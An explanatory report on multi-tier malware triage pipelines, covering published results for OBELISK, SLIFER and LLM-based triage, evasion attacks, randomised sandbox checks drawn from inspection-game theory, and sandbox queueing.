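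Saving 42% of the time would let the same machines process about 1.7 times as many samples. But the experiments used malware collections and excluded samples with no network activity, which were more than half of each original dataset. A screening queue contains mostly benign files, which match no malware family and would run until they finished or reached the time limit. In the earlier example, only 840 of the 10,000 files the defender chose to run were malicious. If all runs took equally long, shortening those 840 by 42% would save less than 4% of the total time.

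## How well do complete pipelines perform in controlled tests?

A defender can calculate sensible thresholds from each tier's error rates and resource use. But those rates usually come from testing one tier at a time, and a pipeline's performance also depends on which files both tiers get wrong. To measure overall performance, researchers run labelled files through the whole pipeline and record which stage decides each one. Much of the published work comes from a group at the universities of Genoa and Cagliari, which has built a series of experimental pipelines for Windows malware since 2024.

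### What OBELISK saves by filtering

Ponte and colleagues built OBELISK, the latest of these pipelines, to compare accuracy, speed and resistance to attack in one system. Its first level has 236 public signatures and an allowlist of 2,648 Windows system files. The second level is a boosted-tree model with 1,000 trees. The third level runs a file in an emulator and passes the report to Nebula, a neural network trained to recognise malicious behaviour. The team trained the models on up to 100,212 files and tested the pipeline on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign files.

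They compared four versions, which differ in whether the static model can clear files and in how much data each model learns from.

| Version | Static model can clear files | Training files for the static model | Training reports for the emulation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Yes | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Yes | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Yes | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461 |

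In OBV2 and OBV3, the static model trains only on files that the signatures and allowlist leave undecided. In OBV3, the emulation model trains only on files in the static model's uncertainty band.

The team ran OBV1, OBV2 and OBV3 with 12 values of δ each, which makes 37 systems with the standard version. δ sets the width of the band of malware probabilities for which files go to the emulator. A larger δ narrows the band, so more files are filtered out before emulation. At the smallest δ, 0.0001, the emulator received every file with a malware probability between 0.01% and 99.99%. At the largest, about 0.037, the band ran from 3.7% to 96.3%.

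The most heavily filtered version, OBV3 with the largest δ, caught about 96% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. It was also the fastest to train. The versions that trained the emulation model on all the reports needed at least 100 hours, most of which went to running the training files in the emulator. In use, most of the filtered systems were about ten times faster than the standard version, which needed at least four seconds per file.

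In the filtered systems that Ponte and colleagues examined level by level, the static model classified about 80% of the test files. Signatures correctly classified another 13%, which left roughly 7% for the emulator.

More filtering also raised recall, even though fewer files got the thorough check, because OBELISK's slower emulation model is less accurate than its faster static model. For example, if the static model gives 1,000 malicious files a 98% probability of being malware, it flags them all at the largest δ but sends them all to the emulation model at the smallest. If the emulation model catches 85% of them, the pipeline misses 150 files that the static model would have flagged at the largest δ. A larger δ also causes the static model to clear some malware by mistake, but in this test the extra detections outnumbered those misses.

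A pipeline with a more accurate second tier might show the opposite trend. Ponte and colleagues expect virtual machines to produce richer reports than their emulator but use considerably more resources. They still recommend the standard version to defenders who care most about accuracy and resistance to attack and can wait several seconds for a verdict.

### False alarms that a threshold cannot remove

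OBELISK has so few signatures because the team discarded every rule that matched a benign training file, to limit false positives. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues ran about 2,700 public rules before a static model. On the newer of their two test sets, the rules caught 34% of the malware but also flagged 0.89% of the benign files.

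A defender can reduce a static model's false alarms by raising its score threshold, but a signature has no threshold to adjust because it either matches or doesn't. The pipeline flagged every file that matched a rule, so no threshold in the static model could bring the false-positive rate below 0.89%. In a stream of a million files with 0.1% malware, these rules would raise about 8,900 false alarms and catch 340 malicious files before the static model scored anything.

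Some of those alarms were arguably correct. When Ponte and colleagues looked up the files on VirusTotal, they found grayware and files that a few antivirus products had also flagged, but also legitimate Python installers. Pruning the rules still seems worthwhile. OBELISK's signatures raised very few false alarms on the test files and caught roughly a quarter of the malware.

The 2025 experiment also tested OBV2's method of training the model only on files the rules left undecided. On files from the training period, a boosted-tree pipeline trained this way did about as well as a model trained on all the files. On files from three months later, it did slightly better at a 1% false-positive rate. A static model therefore does not need training examples that signatures already handle, at least when nobody is trying to evade it.

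A static model can also produce far more false alarms after deployment. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examines a design that sends about 10% of new programs to a sandbox. In a test on 184,103 Windows files, a neural network that reads raw bytes caught 99.92% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the test was easy, because counting how often each byte value occurred gave an AUC of 0.990 on its own.

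The static classifier raised between 1.6 and 5.3 false alarms a day when the compilers and other build tools were familiar, but between 57 and 539 after a shift to different tools. The study recommends monitoring the number of alerts instead of relying on the AUC. It did not run any malware, so it tested the first tier but not the sandbox that would have had to analyze the extra files.

### What should happen when an analysis fails?

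OBELISK's test left out files that the software could not process. This group can be large, since the emulator failed on about 22% of the training files. A working antivirus product has to return a verdict on files like these too.

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) measures how the verdicts available to the early stages affect analysis time. The pipeline, OBELISK's predecessor, checks a file with signatures, then with two static models and finally with Nebula, stopping at the first alarm. The early stages can't clear a file, so every benign file they don't flag goes through the emulator. Analysis took an average of 0.2 seconds for malware and 6.3 seconds for benign files.

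If a stage fails, the file moves on to the next. If the last stage fails, the file gets a default label, which the designer has to choose. The table shows results for both choices of label, with and without the emulation stage, on one set of files that includes malware from before 2018 and another set from April 2022.

| Test files | Pipeline | Recall and false-positive rate, failures labelled benign | Recall and false-positive rate, failures labelled malicious |
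|---|---|---|---|
| Older set | Without emulation | 94%, 2.5% | 95%, 14% |
| Older set | With emulation | 94%, 4.1% | 97%, 38% |
| 2022 set | Without emulation | 88%, 5.8% | 88%, 5.9% |
| 2022 set | With emulation | 89%, 6.4% | 96%, 26% |

On the 2022 files, labelling failures as malicious raises recall by 7 percentage points and the false-positive rate by almost 20. In a stream of a million files, of which 0.1% are malware, that means 70 more detections and about 196,000 more false alarms. Ponte and colleagues conclude that failures should be labelled benign.

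That seems right if the pipeline has to choose between the two labels, but it gives malware authors a reason to write programs that crash the emulator. The SLIFER paper acknowledges this danger and suggests classifying these files with a model that reads raw bytes, since it has no complex preprocessing that could fail. A defender could also run files that fail in a virtual machine, if the budget allows.

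The emulation stage contributed little in either case. When files that failed to emulate were labelled benign, it added one percentage point of recall on the 2022 files and none on the older ones, and it raised the false-positive rate on both. It helped most with keyloggers, programs that record what a user types, raising recall from 43% to 52%. Many emulation failures were in the types of malware that were hardest for the static models to detect, so a more reliable emulator might have helped more.

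SLIFER's lower recall does not show that OBELISK is a better design, because OBELISK's test excluded the failures and its team trained the static and emulation models specifically for the pipeline. SLIFER combined ready-made models, some trained on files from 2018 or earlier.

### What attackers change

Ponte and colleagues tested OBELISK against an attacker by altering 700 malicious test files to resemble harmless programs without changing the files' behavior. They considered four cases, in which the attacker knew nothing about OBELISK's internals, only the signatures, only the static model, or both. They made several altered versions of each file and counted an attack as successful if any version got past OBELISK.

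The standard version was the most robust at almost every level of attacker knowledge, and it tied with others when the attacker knew only the static model. OBV3 was the least robust, although OBV3 with the largest δ had looked best in the ordinary test.

The attacks were more effective when the attacker knew more, and this was especially clear for signatures. Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. Many antivirus products store their signatures on the user's computer, so an attacker may well be able to extract them.

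Heavy filtering created a different weakness. With the largest δ, OBELISK cleared every file that the static model scored at 3.7% or below, without running it in the emulator. An attacker could therefore defeat the whole pipeline by getting a file below that score. OBV3's emulation model, which was trained on only 3,373 reports, detected almost none of the altered files that did reach it.

The damage did not grow steadily with δ. OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust when δ was between about 0.003 and 0.005. OBV3 did best at about 0.003, where its recall under attack averaged less than 10% below the standard version's. Ponte and colleagues recommend OBV3 with this δ for defenders with no single overriding constraint. For those who can accept long training but need fast verdicts, they recommend OBV1 with the same δ.

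Attacks slowed OBELISK down even when they failed. The altered files were larger, which slowed feature extraction, and more of them reached the emulator. An attacker can therefore use up part of the defender's analysis capacity without getting any malware through.

These tests probably make OBELISK look more robust than it is. The attacks targeted only the signatures and the static model because the team found no stable public tools for attacking the emulation model. The team also didn't adjust its files in response to the full pipeline's verdicts, since each attempt would have required waiting for the emulator. A patient attacker could target the emulation model and make those adjustments. The malware came from 2022, and the team didn't measure how much of it was packed, so the figures may not apply to newer or more heavily disguised files.

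SLIFER's results under attack also depend on how it labels failures. The team altered 388 malicious files that the full pipeline had caught, then removed one stage at a time to see how much each one contributed.

| Pipeline | Altered files caught, failures labelled benign | Altered files caught, failures labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 86% | 93% |
| Without emulation | 76% | 76% |
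| Without signatures | 71% | 89% |

Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures contribute more to robustness than emulation does. That holds in the first column, where removing the signatures lowers the figure by 15 percentage points and removing emulation lowers it by 10. In the second column, removing the signatures lowers it by 4 points and removing emulation lowers it by 17. However, much of the emulator's apparent contribution there comes from files it failed to run. A pipeline that treats failures as malicious will flag those files whether or not they are harmful.

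The team also found that some files' scores changed when the emulator ran them several times in one session. Part of the emulation stage's weakness may therefore come from an unreliable emulator rather than from any limit on what behaviour can reveal.

### Language models that read part of a program

A language model could replace the boosted trees in the first tier, but reading all the code in a large program would take too much computation. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can decide after reading a small part. The system first translates the program's machine code back into something like source code, divided into functions, which are named blocks of code that other parts of the program can call. The programs in the study had about 1,200 functions on average, and one had almost 50,000.

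The system then chooses which functions to read first. It gives each one a priority score:

priority = 0.25 × *P* + 0.5 × *B* + 0.25 × *C*

*P* is high for functions that call many others, directly or indirectly. *B* is 1 if a function uses an outside library and sits at the edge of the program's internal call network, and 0 otherwise. *C* measures the function's length. The language model reads the top 10% of functions, but at least 10 (or all of them, if there are fewer) and at most 75. For each, it writes a summary, a suspicion score and the most plausible harmless explanations.

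Next, the model can follow calls through the program and read up to 30 more functions. In the last stage, it reviews its notes without reading new code and labels the program benign, suspicious or malicious. A suspicious verdict means the program should be escalated.

Sava and colleagues ran eight models on 300 malicious and 300 benign Windows programs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balance of errors. It flagged 65% of the malware, escalated 12% and cleared the remaining 23%. It cleared 94% of the benign programs. The system read about 40 functions per program.

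Other models behaved very differently with the same instructions and limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared only 3% of the malware but also only a third of the benign programs, so in a mostly benign stream, about two thirds of all programs would still need handling. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model, flagged 88% of the malware and 63% of the benign programs. Choosing a model therefore partly means choosing thresholds, even though the defender never sets a number.

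#### Later stages rarely recover early misses

The team tested what each stage contributes on a separate set of 200 programs, using the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Across nine configurations, further exploration by the model corrected the verdicts on 30 benign programs and introduced errors on 11. For malware, it corrected 9 and introduced errors on 18, a difference that could be due to chance. In the final configuration, exploration cleared ten more benign programs but caught no more malware.

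Exploration could correct a false alarm because the model could investigate the suspicious function and might find a harmless explanation nearby. If nothing in the first selection looked suspicious, the model had nothing to investigate. The first selection therefore limits recall within this tier, just as the first tier limits recall in a whole pipeline.

This makes the initial ranking important, though the priority formula did not do much better than simpler methods. When the model read only the first selection of functions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and benign programs) was 77.5% with the formula, 76.5% with the longest functions and 72.4% with random ones. With exploration turned on, the model missed 11 of 100 malicious programs with the formula, 18 with the longest functions and 13 with a random selection. The random figure came from the best of five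 draws, so it somewhat overstates how well random selection performs.

Replacing the model's choices of what to read next with random ones also made no significant difference to accuracy. But the model stopped on its own, usually after about five more functions, while the random method used its full allowance of 11 to 25.

#### The best model's queue at 1% malware

Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated 44 of the 600 test programs, and 37 of those were malicious, a precision of 84%. Half the test programs were malicious, but few real streams contain nearly that much malware, so the table applies the same error rates to 10,000 programs of which 1% are malicious.

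| Verdict | Malicious programs | Benign programs | Precision at 1% malware | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 65 | 396 | 14% | 94% |
| Suspicious | 12 | 231 | 5% | 84% |
| Benign | 23 | 9,273 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The precision of the queue falls from 84% to about 5%. The 5% estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven benign programs that the model escalated. The true escalation rate for benign programs could plausibly be from 1% to 5%, which would put precision between about 11% and 2%.

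A sandbox can still handle a queue of 243 programs, and 12 of them (about 5%) are malicious, compared with 1% of the original stream. The 461 programs that the model flags outright are a bigger problem, because 396 of them are flagged wrongly at 1% malware. The defender should probably send these programs to the sandbox too, which would mean 704 runs for at most 77 detections.

Even with escalations included, the model caught only 77% of the malware, while Joyce and colleagues' boosted trees caught 94.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. The two studies used different files, and Sava and colleagues did not test an ordinary classifier on theirs, so they do not claim that language models are more accurate or cheaper. Still, the result gives little reason to replace a static classifier with a model that reads a few dozen functions.

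Some evidence suggests that the models escalated the right kind of program. In the test, 29% of the malware was wrapped in a packer, code protector or installer, all of which can hide a program's contents. Wrapped programs made up 61% of the malware that the models escalated, averaged over the eight models. But they also made up 44% of the malware that the models cleared, so the models often cleared programs that they had too little information to judge. The models also performed worse on large programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the malware among the smallest fifth of programs and 33% among the largest fifth.

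Sava and colleagues also checked whether a second language model could shorten the queue. Passing Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44 escalated programs to Gemini 3.5 Flash left 35 in the queue, and precision in the test rose to 94%. The second model cleared five benign programs and two malicious ones, and it flagged two other malicious ones outright. These numbers come from combining verdicts after the test, and this pair was the best of 56, so a new test would probably show a smaller benefit.

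The study excluded programs that one to nine antivirus products had flagged, though these disputed cases most need triage. It also assumed that no program contained text meant to manipulate the model, and it did not run any of the escalated programs.

### A sandbox that could not settle the uncertain cases

Massidda and colleagues examined what happens after escalation, and the results were poor. Their pipeline for Android apps starts with a static classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions its code calls. They trained it on apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025, set its thresholds with apps from the third quarter, and tested it on 4,760 apps from the fourth. Splitting the apps by date kept the classifier from learning from apps newer than the ones it was tested on, which a random split would have allowed.

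With one threshold, the classifier labeled 86.5% of the test apps correctly. With two, it deferred 6.7% of the apps and labeled 89% of the rest correctly. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it would have been right on only about half of the deferred apps. The uncertainty band therefore served its purpose of selecting apps on which the static model did little better than chance.

The team submitted 50 malicious and 50 benign apps from this group to ANY.RUN, a commercial sandbox. Each app ran twice, once automatically and once while a person used it.

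| Apps and type of run | Malicious | Suspicious | No threats detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, automatic | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| Malware, with a person | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| Benign, automatic | 22 | 13 | 16 |
| Benign, with a person | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The published counts for the automatic benign runs add up to 51, so one of them must be wrong, but this hardly affects the result.

Automatic runs labelled only 14% of the malware as malicious. When a person used the apps, that share rose to 54%, and another 26% was labelled suspicious. This suggests that much of the malware acted maliciously only after user input. Küchler and colleagues suspected the same of some Windows malware that displayed message boxes in their sandbox.

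The automatic runs labelled about 44% of the benign apps malicious, three times the share for malware, so an automatic verdict of "malicious" was evidence that a deferred app was benign. With a person using the apps, the sandbox labelled 54% of the malware and 40% of the benign apps malicious, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of 50. If "suspicious" verdicts also count as detections, the shares are 80% and 78%, and the sandbox barely distinguishes the two groups.

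Massidda and colleagues point out that these benign apps reached the sandbox because they resembled malware. A private network service or an internet calling app needs network or microphone access, as spyware does, so its behaviour may look just as suspicious as its code. Because both tiers can misjudge the same apps, the second tier's average accuracy is misleading. Some labels may also be wrong, since an app counted as benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged it.

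A test of 100 apps with one sandbox cannot show how well other second tiers would do. The team also did not calculate the pipeline's overall accuracy with the sandbox's verdicts included. But if a defender had counted only "malicious" verdicts as detections, the runs in which a person operated the apps would have given the right answer for 57 of the 100. That is hardly better than the static model's estimated performance on the same apps, and someone would have had to use every app by hand.

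Massidda and colleagues propose simulating a user's taps and typing so that the sandbox can trigger hidden behaviour without a person. This might catch much of the missed malware with less effort than manual testing. It would not solve the problem with benign apps, because the sandbox found no threats in about 16 of them when they ran automatically and in only 11 when a person used them.

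## What should the defender do when attackers aim at the first tier?

Most of the recall figures so far come from malware that researchers happened to collect. An attacker who expects a first tier will prefer to send whatever that tier handles worst.

### Average recall and worst-case recall

Recall is an average over the malware in a test. Suppose the malware in the running example uses three kinds of disguise, and the first tier handles some better than others. The sandbox catches 90% of the malware that reaches it.

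| Disguise | Share of malware today | First-tier recall | Recall of both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 89% |
| B | 30% | 97% | 87% |
| C | 10% | 65% | 59% |
| All three | 100% | 95% | 86% |

If every attacker switches to disguise C, the pipeline catches 585 of 1,000 malicious samples instead of 855. A perfect sandbox would raise that only to 650, because the first tier clears the other 350. Worst-case recall, the recall on the variant attackers would choose, is therefore the relevant measure against them. At the first tier it is 65%, although average recall is 95%.

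The first tier's detection rate drops further if an attacker can make several versions of a file and needs only one to get through. If the first tier escalates each version 65% of the time and its errors are independent, it would escalate all five of five versions only 12% of the time (0.65⁵). Real versions resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher. Ponte and colleagues scored OBELISK by this stricter standard, but a measured worst case covers only the attacks someone has tried.

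Published results show that detectors can perform much worse on malware chosen by an attacker than on average malware. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes an earlier detector for attacks that misuse Windows' own command-line tools. Its accuracy was 93.8% on validation data, 52% on commands from the state-sponsored Volt Typhoon campaign and 48% on disguised variants. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a study with 379,680 attack evaluations, five attack methods succeeded 88% to 100% of the time against one type of malware classifier when the attacker had practised on a matching model. The random baseline succeeded 91% of the time, so the attacker's skill made little difference in that setting.

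Even when a detector is tested on altered malware, its average accuracy can hide the worst case. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) applied five classes of change to ransomware. The accuracy of a detector based on static signatures fell below 50% for two of the classes, and an attacker would choose one of those two.

### Checking cleared samples at random

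A defender can send a random share of the samples that the first tier clears to the sandbox, regardless of score. In the running example, the first tier clears 979,070 of the million samples, 50 of them malicious. Checking 1% of these takes about 9,800 extra sandbox runs, an increase of 47%. At the sandbox's usual false-positive rate, these runs would also add about 98 false alarms to the existing 200.

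The direct return from random checks is tiny. The defender selects 1% of evading samples at random, and the sandbox catches 90% of those, so the check stops 0.9% of evading samples. Out of 50, it would catch 0.45 on average. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 runs, each random run saves, on average, about a twentieth of what it costs. Under the cost rule for thresholds, the defender would do none of these runs.

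The defender's odds improve when an attacker sends many copies. If the attacker sends 100 and the defender draws independently for each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. After a catch, analysts can write a signature that blocks the remaining copies. On average the first catch comes at about the 111th copy, so in a campaign of 10,000 copies the defender could still stop most of them.

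The 60% chance holds only if the defender makes a separate draw for each arrival. Many systems store one verdict per hash, and if 100 identical copies share a single draw, the chance falls back to 0.9%. The copies also have to be similar enough for one signature to match them all.

The sandbox also has to recognise the malware. If it always misses the same 10% of malware and always catches the rest, the average chance of a catch is 57%, only slightly below 60%. But the chance is zero for a sample that reliably hides from the sandbox, however many copies the defender runs.

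### Which attackers would stay away?

Since random checks catch so little directly, their value depends mostly on whether they discourage attacks, though they also help the defender estimate what the first tier misses. Game theorists study deterrence with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a simple version in which a violator loses 1 if inspected and gains 2 otherwise. If obeying the rule yields 0, violating it stops being worthwhile once the chance of inspection exceeds two thirds.

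For triage, let *q* be the share of cleared samples that the defender checks and *r* the sandbox's recall on them. The attacker gains *G* from an undetected sample and loses *F* if the sandbox catches it. An attack has a negative expected payoff when:

*q* × *r* × (*G* + *F*) > *G*

With *q* at 1% and *r* at 90%, *F* has to be more than 110 times *G*. Few attackers have that much to lose from one file. If a single catch ruins the whole campaign of 100 copies, the 60% chance of exposure replaces *q* × *r*, and the loss only has to exceed about 0.7 times the gain.

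A 1% check could deter an operator who reuses something expensive across many targets, such as an unpublished software flaw or a stolen signing certificate. It won't deter someone who sends one carefully prepared file to one company, because the chance of exposure is under 1%. It also won't deter someone whose software generates new variants, because that person can easily replace an exposed one.

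To deter the single-file attacker, the defender would have to check cleared samples at a much higher rate. If an attacker who is caught loses nine times as much as a success is worth, the defender has to check 11% of them. That is about 109,000 runs, five times the sandbox's existing load.

Commitment also matters, because without it the simple game has no stable outcome in which everyone obeys. If nobody broke the rule, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and breaking it would become worthwhile again. Both players therefore choose at random, and some violations go ahead. *Inspection and crime prevention* shows that this is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating.

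*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a variant, going back to the mathematician Michael Maschler, in which the inspector can announce an inspection rate and be bound by it. The inspector announces the rate at which the other player does equally well by violating or obeying, and the other player obeys. A slightly higher rate would make obeying the better choice. A security team that cancels its random checks after a quiet month gives up the advantage of being bound to a rate.

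The computer security researcher Matt Blaze argues that unpredictable airport screening doesn't deter attackers who benefit even from being detected, for instance because the disruption serves their purpose. In the formula, *F* is then negative, and if the gain from detection is at least *G*, no rate of checking will deter them.

### Dividing a budget when the attacker is watching

An attacker may also choose to attack where the defender checks least. Suppose a defender has 2,000 cleared files, 1,000 bound for payroll servers and 1,000 for office laptops, but can run only 1,000 of them in the sandbox. An undetected attack does 10 units of harm on a payroll server and 5 on a laptop. Assume for simplicity that the sandbox catches every malicious file it runs.

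| Rule | Payroll files run | Laptop files run | Attacker's best choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable first | 100% | 0% | Laptops | 5 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | Payroll | 5 |
| Best random split | 67% | 33% | Either | 3.3 |

Let *a* be the share of payroll files the defender runs, which leaves enough capacity to run a share 1 − *a* of the laptop files. The expected harm is then 10 × (1 − *a*) from an attack on a payroll server and 5 × *a* from an attack on a laptop. If these differ, the attacker chooses the target with the larger expected harm, and the defender can reduce that harm by moving runs there. The best split therefore makes them equal, which happens when *a* is two thirds. Knowing the split doesn't help the attacker, as long as nobody can predict which files will run.

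*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) develops a full version of this calculation for US airports, called a threat screening game. The game sorts passengers into categories by assessed risk and flight. Each type of equipment can handle a limited number of people per hour and detects some weapons better than others. The screener commits to a probability of using each type of equipment on each category of passenger. The attacker sees those probabilities, then chooses an arrival time, a category to pose as and a weapon. The screener aims to minimise the expected harm from the attacker's best choice.

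In simulations, a strategy that used both risk level and flight did better than one that used risk level alone, which left some flights poorly protected. The exact optimum is hard to compute because the number of possible assignments grows exponentially, but an approximate algorithm matched the theoretical upper limit in the games that Brown and colleagues tested.

*Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, adapted the model to security alerts, using a scenario developed with the US Air Force. Analysts differ in skill and speed, and each attack has some probability of producing a high, medium or low alert. If analysts always investigate the most valuable systems first, an attacker who learns this can work on the less valuable ones indefinitely. In simulated games with four alert types, the expected loss was 7.52 under the game-theoretic allocation, 17% less than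 the 9.09 under the most-critical-first rule. Random allocation had an expected loss of 9.65. However, the simulated attacker followed the model's assumptions exactly, which favours a strategy designed for that model.

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Laszka (2017) has the defender draw a random ordering of alert types and work through it until the budget runs out. Every type then has some chance of coming early, whereas with a fixed order the last types may never be examined.

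These models rest on assumptions that may fail in malware triage:

- **The attacker knows the defender's strategy.** Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) quotes an airport police official who said that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) accepts that the assumption may not always be appropriate. It matters little if the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. In that case, as Schlenker and colleagues note, the defender's best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker sees it first.
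- **Both sides know how much harmless traffic to expect.** *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises Schlenker and colleagues' model for treating the number of false alerts as fixed and known, and Laszka's for setting priorities before any alerts arrive. Attackers may prefer busy periods, or create them.
- **Some categories are closed to the attacker.** In Brown and colleagues' model, a passenger can't choose the risk level that the authorities assign. A malware author can alter much of what a static classifier measures. If an attacker can get a low score at will, the defender gains nothing by dividing files by suspicion, and should divide the random checks by potential harm, as in the example.

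### How long do secret rules stay secret?

Many defenders rely on attackers not knowing the rules. In OBELISK, signatures stopped about three times as many attacks when the attacker didn't know them. But keeping thresholds secret may help less than keeping signatures secret. Ponte and colleagues' simulated attackers never knew the deployed thresholds, but they guessed a reasonable one from outside data and many of their files still got through.

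Attackers can also learn a secret screening rule by watching what happens to their own samples. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) made this argument about a secret computer profile that selected airline passengers for extra searches. Passengers could tell whether the system had selected them. Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers. If it selects all of them at random, every attacker faces an 8% chance of a search. If it selects 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who has learned that the profile clears him faces only a 2% chance.

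Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that what attackers learn can also discourage them. In their example, the profile selects a lone attacker with probability 60%. The extra search catches him 85% of the time and the basic one 20%, so his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%. He will attack only if his chance is at least 25%. If he first takes a harmless trial flight and the profile selects him, he gives up, because his chance of success would be only 15%. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The trial flight therefore lowers his overall chance from 41% to 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

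This reply is weaker for malware because it depends on an attacker who has only one identity and would rather give up than fail. A malware author can discard a detected variant and try another, and an author with enough variants would get the full 80% in this example. Martonosi and Barnett doubted that terrorist groups had an unlimited supply of unconnected members, but software can produce variants automatically.

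A defender can slow down attackers who are trying to learn its signatures. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026) proposes adding extra signatures around the ones that need protection. Their matches make the feedback less precise, so an attacker needs more queries to find out which part of a file triggered an alarm. The protected signatures can still leak eventually. Hiding the rules also causes problems for honest users, since a software company whose program the antivirus wrongly flags can't see which rule it broke.

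Random checks don't lose effectiveness in the same way. The defender can publish the 1% rate, because only the outcome of each new draw has to stay secret. If the draws are unpredictable, an attacker who learns that the defender didn't check the last sample learns nothing about whether the defender will check the next one.

### Changing what the first tier clears

The defender can vary the first tier to make it harder for attackers to prepare. Suppose classifier A catches 95% of variant Y but only 30% of variant X, and classifier B does the reverse. If the defender always uses A, attackers send X, and 70% of it gets through. Picking a classifier at random for each file catches 62.5% of each variant. Escalating a file whenever either classifier flags it catches at least 95% of each, but could double the benign escalations from 19,980 to 39,960.

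All of this assumes that the classifiers have different weaknesses. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* describes a detector that combines several stages and hardware traces. Its accuracy was 88.3% on altered samples, only 4.1 points lower than on unaltered ones. The three detectors it was compared with did much worse on average. This result supports using varied evidence, although the alterations came from five preset classes and not from an attacker who adapted to the new design.

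The defender can also narrow the range of scores that the first tier clears. OBELISK resisted attacks better with a moderately narrow range than with the widest one. But if narrowing the range raises the first tier's false-positive rate from 2% to 10%, the sandbox needs about 80,000 more runs, which brings its total load to nearly five times the original. The extra runs help against malware that scores just below the old threshold, but not against malware with very low scores. Using the same 80,000 runs on randomly chosen cleared files would catch about 7% of evading samples, whatever their scores. Narrowing is therefore better than random checks only when attackers barely get through.

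Martonosi and Barnett's model suggests another option. At an airport, even passengers whom the profile clears walk through a metal detector. When random selection is rare, the chance of stopping an attacker is approximately:

*p*₁ + *C* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is the detection rate of the basic search, *p*₂ that of the extra search and *C* the chance that the profile selects the attacker. In the paper's example, adding 10 percentage points to both detection rates stops 10 more of every 100 attackers, while adding 10 points to *C* stops only 6.5 more. Everyone passes through the basic search, so improving it helps even against attackers the profile misses.

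In most triage pipelines, cleared files get no further check, so *p*₁ is zero and the formula reduces to first-tier recall times conditional recall. Giving each cleared file a short emulator run would make *p*₁ positive. At 8.1 seconds per file, these runs would occupy 92 machines for a day in the running example, while five-minute sandbox runs on all the escalated files would occupy 73. The benefit might also be small, since OBELISK's emulation model rarely stopped altered files that had already passed its static model. Random checks are easier to fit within a fixed amount of machine time.

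### Retraining

When analysts find malware that the first tier cleared, they can add it to the training data. How much this helps depends on how quickly attackers find new ways to evade detection. *NetGuise* (2026) measured this in a different field, internet censorship, where the defender was a censor trying to recognise forbidden traffic and the attacker disguised it. Both sides retrained after each round. Retraining reduced the attacker's success rate by 19.6% in the first round, 10.4% in the second, 5.6% in the third and 3.3% in the fourth.

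Each round of retraining helped a little more than half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, all later rounds together would add only four or five percentage points. Catching the remaining disguises also required a stricter classifier, which increased the risk of blocking legitimate traffic. Malware classifiers may respond differently, but a defender should expect the first retraining to help most.

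Retraining also requires examples of the malware that evades the first tier, but few of these reach the sandbox. Some defenders look for unfamiliar malware with a drift detector, which ranks samples by how much they differ from the training data and sends the most unusual ones to analysts. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests attacks on this step. In most of its experiments, an attack succeeds if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500 most unusual samples. Attackers can target any review queue that depends entirely on scores, so some of the samples used for retraining should be chosen at random.

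## What happens when the expensive tier runs out of capacity?

An attacker can also get malware through without fooling either tier, by overloading the second. An ordinary busy day can have the same effect. The harm depends on how quickly the queue grows and what the defender does with the samples in it.

### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Suppose one sandbox machine runs every sample for exactly five minutes, so it can handle 288 a day. Its utilisation, *u*, is the share of the time that it is busy. If samples arrive at random times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a run starts:

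average wait = run time × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

As *u* approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises steeply.

| Utilisation | Samples a day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 144 | 2.5 minutes |
| 80% | 230 | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 259 | 22.5 minutes |
| 95% | 274 | 47.5 minutes |
| 99% | 285 | about 4 hours |

Raising utilisation from 90% to 99% lets the expensive tier process 10% more samples but makes the average wait 11 times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and a machine that is nearly always busy has little idle time to catch up. Waits are also longer if some jobs take much more time than others, as they do for human analysts. If the standard deviation of the job times equals their average, the wait is twice what it would be if every job took the same time.

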